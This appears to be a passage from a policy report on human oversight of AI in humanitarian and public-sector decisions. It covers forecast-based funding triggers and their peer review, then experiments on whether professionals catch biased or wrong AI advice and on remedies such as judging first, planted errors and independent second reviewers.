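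WFP's release was also outside the three regions in the CERF framework. Anticipation Hub's *Model Report* describes the peer-reviewed trigger as covering Bicol and Eastern Visayas, in the centre and east of the country, but the families WFP paid live in northern Luzon. The model may work just as well there, but it needs a separate test because house construction can vary by region. The storm destroyed 25,764 houses nationwide and damaged another 271,023. WFP's summary doesn't include how many the model had predicted, so outsiders can't use those figures to judge the model.

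AI's role in such releases is easy to overstate. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) reports that Nigeria's flood framework uses both GloFAS and Google's AI-based Flood Hub. However, WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) attributes the decision to release $7 million in September 2025 to a GloFAS river forecast. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the flood forecasts, according to the Anticipation Hub (2025), and the flood occurred.

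### Who reviews the models

If nobody will debate a forecast when it is issued, someone needs to examine the model beforehand. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) was a first attempt to set standards for such reviews. It responds to several concerns, including that a model may fail to predict a crisis, or may make a prediction that an agency can't act on because of its mandate or budget.

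The Centre for Humanitarian Data tried out the process on the Danish Refugee Council's displacement forecasting model. *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes a "model card" that documents the model and an evaluation matrix that organises the technical assessment. When the model is ready for use, the Centre carries out an ethical review and issues a final report. The Centre also planned a pool of reviewers, and approached epidemiologists and ethics experts to examine one of its own models.

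The technical reviewer of 510's typhoon model looked at its intended use, how 510 had developed it and how well 510 had tested it. According to Anticipation Hub, the recommendations included stating clearly which combination of probability and damage counts as a trigger, giving more information about the data sources and how often 510 updates them, and specifying how much variation in the results is acceptable.

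It helps to settle early how much damage must be forecast, and with what probability, before funds are released. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that a storm will destroy 5,000 houses and a 30% chance that it will destroy 20,000. If the framework's only criterion is that "the model predicts severe damage", two competent people could read the same output and disagree about whether to release $6 million.

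An unfavourable review may not stop anyone from using a model. Poirier, in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, describes the process as "advisory support", which suggests that reviewers can recommend changes but not forbid a model's use. The Emergency Relief Coordinator can refuse to endorse a framework, and would have good reason to if the review found that the framework's trigger had missed half of the past typhoons. Making a satisfactory review a condition of endorsement would give the reviewers' recommendations more force.

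The Centre's independence is limited too. It is part of OCHA, which uses the typhoon trigger, and it worked with 510 and the ISI Foundation on a version of the model that makes predictions for smaller areas. Under the UN's model policy, organisations should keep testers separate from developers, so reviewers from outside OCHA should examine that version.

### Why famine is different

Agencies classify famine in almost the opposite way. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger shared by governments, UN agencies and charities. Their analysts meet to review the evidence on diets, malnutrition and deaths, and agree on a phase for each area. If they think an area may be in famine, a separate Famine Review Committee of independent experts reviews their conclusion and can disagree with it.

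Famine also has numerical thresholds. Broadly, at least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children must be acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease must be killing at least two people per 10,000 every day, which is 40 deaths a day in a district of 200,000 people.

Deaths cannot be measured directly, as a river's level can at a gauging station. Fighting may keep survey teams out, families may bury relatives without reporting the deaths, and the only malnutrition figures may come from a clinic that sees the sickest children. The analysts have to decide how much weight to give each source, and a government or an armed group may dislike their conclusion. A second group that took no part in the first analysis can catch mistakes and make the result harder to dismiss.

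Classifying a famine takes time that starving people don't have. Donors therefore shouldn't wait for a famine classification before sending food, since people are already dying of hunger in the phase below it. The classification is slow because it is a public finding that has to withstand challenges, whereas an early payment only has to be a reasonable risk.

WFP's HungerMap uses machine learning to estimate how many people aren't eating enough in places without recent surveys. If the estimate for a district suddenly worsens, WFP could send a survey team there first, or an agency could release a small sum for preparations. IPC analysts could also recheck an area they had thought was safe.

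Counting such an estimate as another observation alongside the surveys would be a mistake. A model that learned from past droughts may associate hunger with poor rain and high prices. In a besieged town after a good harvest, the rain looks normal and there may be no market left to supply prices, so the model could miss the hunger. It also can't establish that 40 people died yesterday, because someone has to count the deaths.

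### When to leave the decision to the rule

Automatic release makes most sense when the hazard comes often enough to test the trigger, warning times are short, and a mistaken payment still does some good. Paying cash before river floods meets all three conditions reasonably well. In Bangladesh, a reviewer could more easily find the necessary time, sources and authority while the plan was being written than on a Saturday afternoon in July, ten days before a flood.

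The strongest objection to releasing funds by a fixed rule is that the rule doesn't cover situations its designers overlooked. It will pay out on a forecast corrupted by a broken sensor, and it will do nothing about a flood from a river it doesn't include. A full debate before every release would deal with both problems, but it would use up the days of warning that the forecast provided.

A narrower check might take ten minutes. Before the money goes out, the person confirming the trigger can make sure that the figure comes from the right station and the current forecast, and is in the right units. The framework should let that person stop a release for technical faults like these, but not because the forecast seems too pessimistic.

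People need more freedom to release funds without a model trigger than to block a release. If local staff see water rising when the model forecasts no flood, they should be able to request money under a looser procedure, similar to the observational trigger in the Philippines. Agencies would have to record these requests and compare them with what happened, because staff also raise false alarms.

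After each season, someone also has to review the dates when the trigger was not activated. The 39-hour flood of 29 June did not lead to a release of funds, and a report about the flood that did could easily omit it.

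## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Most rules on human review are based on the assumption that reviewers will notice flaws in AI findings. This is hard to test in everyday work because nobody has a complete list of the errors that reviewers miss. In an experiment, researchers can choose the flaw, show the same flawed advice to hundreds of people and count how many follow it.

### Lenders and recruiters

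The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether bank and human resources staff catch AI errors. It announced the study on 10 January 2025 in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they already knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

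The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI used neither. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

That summer, 1,411 professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR staff earned more if the person they hired was good at sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. All of them saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. 460 professionals decided without AI grades, 477 also saw the generic AI's grades, and 474 also saw the fair AI's grades.

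The professionals had a good chance to notice the generic AI's flaw. The researchers told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and asked a question to check that they had understood. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so they could see when it gave a woman lower marks because of her gender.

The professionals followed the advice of the generic AI as often as that of the fair one. Even when an AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one.

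They would have earned more by following either AI. The table shows the average repayment on a loan of 100 points for bankers and the average number of correct sums for HR staff.

| Group | Result of people's choices | Result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Bankers, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| HR staff, no AI | 59.1 | – |
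| HR staff, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| HR staff, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The AI's lead may be somewhat exaggerated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that they did not test the models on a separate group of applicants, so the models may do less well with new people.

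### Why oversight did not remove the discrimination

Without AI, the professionals leaned slightly towards women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, according to the regression in the report. The same regression implies that German professionals chose a German over a similar Italian about 56% of the time, while Italian professionals chose almost evenly between the two.

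The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians and more likely to choose men, and male professionals ended up favouring men. Gaudeul and colleagues say in their summary that the generic AI introduced a bias against women in the whole group, but in their detailed analysis they say it only reduced the bias against men.

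These effects are small, partly because the professionals ignored most of the advice. Anyone who had always followed the generic AI would have favoured men much more strongly. Human oversight therefore weakened the influence of both the AI's discrimination and its useful predictions.

To remove an AI's bias, people have to resist its bad advice more than its good advice, but these professionals resisted both equally. Before seeing any applicants, they also told the researchers which types they favoured. Those who preferred Italians chose more Italians, and this tendency was about as strong with either AI as without one.

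The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who generally saw their job as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Several also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

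Some interviewees welcomed AI explanations because these might confirm a decision they had already made. An official who reads an explanation looking for confirmation is unlikely to find a mistake in it.

In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. But many of them may have paid little attention. Even without AI, their choices were no better than random, and the differences between applicants explained only about 3% of the variation. The average payment was around five euros, so some people may simply have clicked through the 12 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and a human decision-maker are not enough to remove discrimination, but much weaker evidence that professionals distrust AI.

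The professionals who said in the questionnaire that they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the rest. An organisation that asks its reviewers how carefully they check AI findings may therefore learn very little about what they actually do.

### Following advice that fits

Reviewers can show selective adherence, following AI advice when it fits what they already believe and doubting it when it doesn't. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this in *‘Just like I thought’* by giving Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

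This is partly reassuring, because an officer who knows a district well may reject a bad recommendation. But a correct recommendation won't help much if the officer's intuition is wrong.

*Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments on automation bias and bias from stereotypes. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or a human expert had made the prediction.

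Neither pattern appeared in the third experiment, which used civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Similarly, in an experiment that Gaudeul and colleagues cite, only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI.

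Other researchers have found strong automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

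These findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser, while Dratsch and colleagues asked how often people go wrong when the advice is wrong. A policy analyst could trust software and colleagues equally and still pass on most of the mistakes of both. The second question is more useful to an organisation that wants fewer errors in its reports.

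The tasks also differed. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous scan may have no strong opinion, so a suggestion can easily influence her judgment, whereas most people already have opinions about men and women or Germans and Italians.

Selective adherence can distort a policy paper even when its author checks many of the AI's findings. Suppose an analyst believes that free school meals improve attendance, and an AI system gives her 100 findings from past projects. Half support her view and half contradict it, and five findings in each half are wrong. She checks 80% of the unwelcome findings but only 20% of the welcome ones, and recognises every error in the findings she checks. On average, she removes four errors from the unwelcome half and one from the welcome half, so four of the five remaining errors favour school meals.

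She has checked half of the findings, a respectable effort, but a manager who looked only at that number would not know that her checking had made the paper more one-sided. She could avoid this by choosing findings to check at random, or by asking a colleague who doubts the benefits of school meals to check the half she welcomed.

### How a finished text affects checking

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw grades in a table, but analysts are more likely to get several paragraphs of confident prose, which can influence them in other ways.

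In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

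An organisation could therefore ask for shorter answers and for wording that separates confident claims from doubtful ones. Such wording helps only if the claims marked as doubtful are more likely to be wrong. If a chatbot adds "this may be incomplete" to every summary, the warning doesn't help a reviewer decide which summary to check.

In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

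An explanation and an answer from the same model can share the same mistake. If a model misreads a table, it can still produce a clear explanation of the wrong figure. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare with the answer, but this helps only if the link works and someone reads the page. Some of the links in ENISA's footnotes did not work.

The contradictions also give readers a reason to doubt the answer without opening anything else. But better models will presumably contradict themselves less often, so their remaining errors could be harder to notice, even if there are fewer of them.

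These experiments used questions with definite answers, so they don't directly show how people review a 20-page summary or whether they notice omissions.

Expertise seems to help, but not enough to rely on. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than beginners, but still got over half of those scans wrong. Of the bankers and HR staff, 44% had worked in their field for more than five years. However, recruiters rarely have to predict how well a stranger will add up numbers, so their experience may not have helped much.

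There is less evidence on time pressure. Most of the professionals said they cared more about making correct decisions than fast ones, but this had no clear connection with how far they followed the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues didn't vary the time available, so their results can't show how a careful analyst would act with 20 minutes left before a board meeting.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

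When an AI system makes fewer mistakes, reviewers are more likely to miss each one that remains. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the general problem in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

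Boredom may be part of the reason, but even an alert and sensible reviewer will challenge fewer findings if she knows that errors are rare. Suppose she notices something odd in an AI summary, such as an unusually round number, and this oddity is ten times as common in wrong findings as in correct ones. She can work out how suspicious to be with Bayes' rule:

odds that the finding is wrong = usual odds of an error × 10

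If one finding in five is wrong, the odds that a given finding is wrong are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The round number raises those odds tenfold to 2.5, a probability of about 71%, so the reviewer will probably open the source.

If only one finding in 100 is wrong, the usual odds of an error are 1 to 99. The same round number raises them to about 1 to 10, a probability of roughly 9%. She would have to investigate about 11 such findings to catch one error, which would take nearly three hours at 15 minutes each. Accepting the number without investigating may be a reasonable use of her time, even though it occasionally lets through a mistake.

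Whether three hours of checking is reasonable depends on how much harm the mistake would do. That is far too long to spend finding a wrong date in a footnote, but well worth it for a figure that determines which districts receive food. A manager therefore needs to tell reviewers which findings matter most, since a general request to be careful does not help them decide when to spend that long.

Rare errors also make it hard to assess the reviewer. If a tool makes two mistakes in 200 findings and she catches one, that is too little evidence to tell whether she usually catches errors or usually misses them.

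### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, drew a more radical conclusion from such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that they have two basic problems.

Policies that require human oversight of algorithms have two problems. The first is that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they often make the result worse when they override it. The second, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or inappropriate system, because the person making the final decision is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the government and the software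 company can then blame that person.

Suppose an aid agency is considering a tool that ranks villages for food aid, and a test shows that it often overlooks people who have recently fled their homes. The agency's board would probably reject the tool if no one reviewed its output, but it may approve the tool if the proposal promises that a field officer will check every list. The officer receives 80 lists a week and has no separate record of where displaced people live. If a camp then gets no food, the board can point out that she approved the list.

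In this case the human check has made the agency less safe, because the agency would not have bought the tool without it. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since the board may believe that the officer will notice what the software missed.

Green would instead require an agency to justify, before using an algorithm, why it is suitable for the decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review that justification.

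One reply is that human review can work if somebody has tested it under realistic conditions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had six facts about each applicant and could not find out more. An analyst who can open the original report is in a much better position. There is also evidence that a fair AI can improve human decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), who found that AI could help close a gender gap in hiring by correcting evaluators' beliefs.

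Green could accept most of this reply, because his proposal allows human oversight where there is evidence for it. The disagreement is over what an organisation should do while it has no such evidence. UN and EU rules mostly allow it to use the tool and name a reviewer, whereas Green would make it wait. Waiting seems right for a tool that affects who gets food, but excessive for one that sorts newsletter articles.

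### What the remedies achieve and cost

One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think: having them wait for the advice, and having them ask for it. Taken together, the three designs made the 199 participants less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than the rest.

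Judging a report before seeing the AI summary also takes time. An analyst who has already read all 60 pages hardly needs the summary, which is the European Ombudsman's point about lost time savings. She could limit the practice to five reports out of 50, chosen at random. Her first judgement will also reflect her own prejudices, so judging first protects more against automation bias than against selective adherence.

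Planting errors in AI outputs can help reviewers catch real errors when these are rare. In a 2007 follow-up to the picture experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback. This helped them keep finding targets when these became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target, rather than better at seeing one, so an organisation should also expect more false alarms.

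In the example of the reviewer and the round numbers, planting five errors in every 100 findings would raise the error rate from 1% to almost 6%. A finding with round numbers would then have a 38% chance of being wrong, instead of 9%, so she would have a much better reason to open the source. But someone has to write the false findings, keep a list of them and remove them all before publication, because a planted error that reached a board paper would be hard to explain.

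Organisations can also use planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of error the organisation planted. Changing numbers doesn't test whether she would notice a missing objection, so some tests should involve removing a sentence that states one.

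If two reviewers working independently each catch 70% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 91%. In practice they usually catch fewer, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of these, while the other 40 are hard and each catches 32.5%. One reviewer still catches 70 errors, but two catch only about 82, for twice the working time.

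A second reviewer adds even less when she shares the first reviewer's opinions. A second German banker would be a poor check on a colleague's preference for German applicants. The second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge or views, and she should write her conclusions before seeing the first reviewer's.

Checking each claim against its source is the most direct way to find false statements in a text. At ten minutes per claim, checking 30 claims takes five hours. This method leaves less room for selective adherence, because the reviewer has to check the claims she likes as well as those she doubts. Omissions still need a separate check.

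Another AI can check the same 30 claims in minutes, and the organisation can repeat the check after every edit. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI reviewers caught wrongly added items far more often than missing ones. The AI checker is probably most useful for listing possible errors, which a person then compares with the sources.

That person may treat the checker's warnings like any other advice, accepting the ones that suit her and dismissing the rest. She should have to open the source before dismissing a warning, and note what she found.

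Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing the overrides too, because people sometimes reject a good recommendation for a bad reason. Their experiment did not test this. Such a review would have been useful for the fair AI, since the records would have shown German bankers overriding its recommendations in favour of Germans.

### From loan applications to policy papers

The exact figures from lending and hiring don't carry over to policy work. Analysts at an international organisation may follow AI advice more or less than 55% of the time, and any preference they have for German projects may be larger or smaller than German bankers' preference for German borrowers.

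Analysts have some advantages over the people in the experiments. They can usually open the source, ask a colleague and take longer than a few seconds. Their names may be on the paper, and they may have to defend it to people who know the subject. These advantages should make them better at finding errors, provided they suspect that something is wrong.

A banker eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a policy analyst may wait years to find out whether a policy worked, and even then can rarely tell whether one sentence in a summary made the difference. The interviewees' wish for feedback therefore applies even more to policy work. The experiments also mostly tested whether people notice bad advice, while an analyst must also notice what a summary leaves out.

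Selective adherence seems likely to carry over to international organisations, because it appeared in quite different tasks and analysts often have strong views on their subject. Loyalty to the employer seems likely to carry over too. If an agency has spent ten years promoting cash payments, its staff may ask few questions about an AI summary that praises the payments, while an outside reviewer would have less to lose by asking.

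An organisation can test how well its own review works. Suppose 20 analysts each check 24 old AI findings against their sources, and half of the findings contain a planted error. Ten analysts read the source before the finding, and the other ten do the reverse. At ten minutes per finding, this takes 80 working hours. If the first group catches 96 of its 120 errors (80%) and the second catches 72 of 120 (60%), chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

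The analysts will soon realise that the test is full of errors and will look harder than they normally do. Putting errors in only three of the 24 findings would be more realistic, but the same percentages would then mean 24 errors caught against 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The organisation could avoid both problems by planting errors in ordinary work over a longer period. Planting an error in one of every 20 findings would give it 50 planted errors for every 1,000 findings reviewed, and the analysts would not know when they were being tested.
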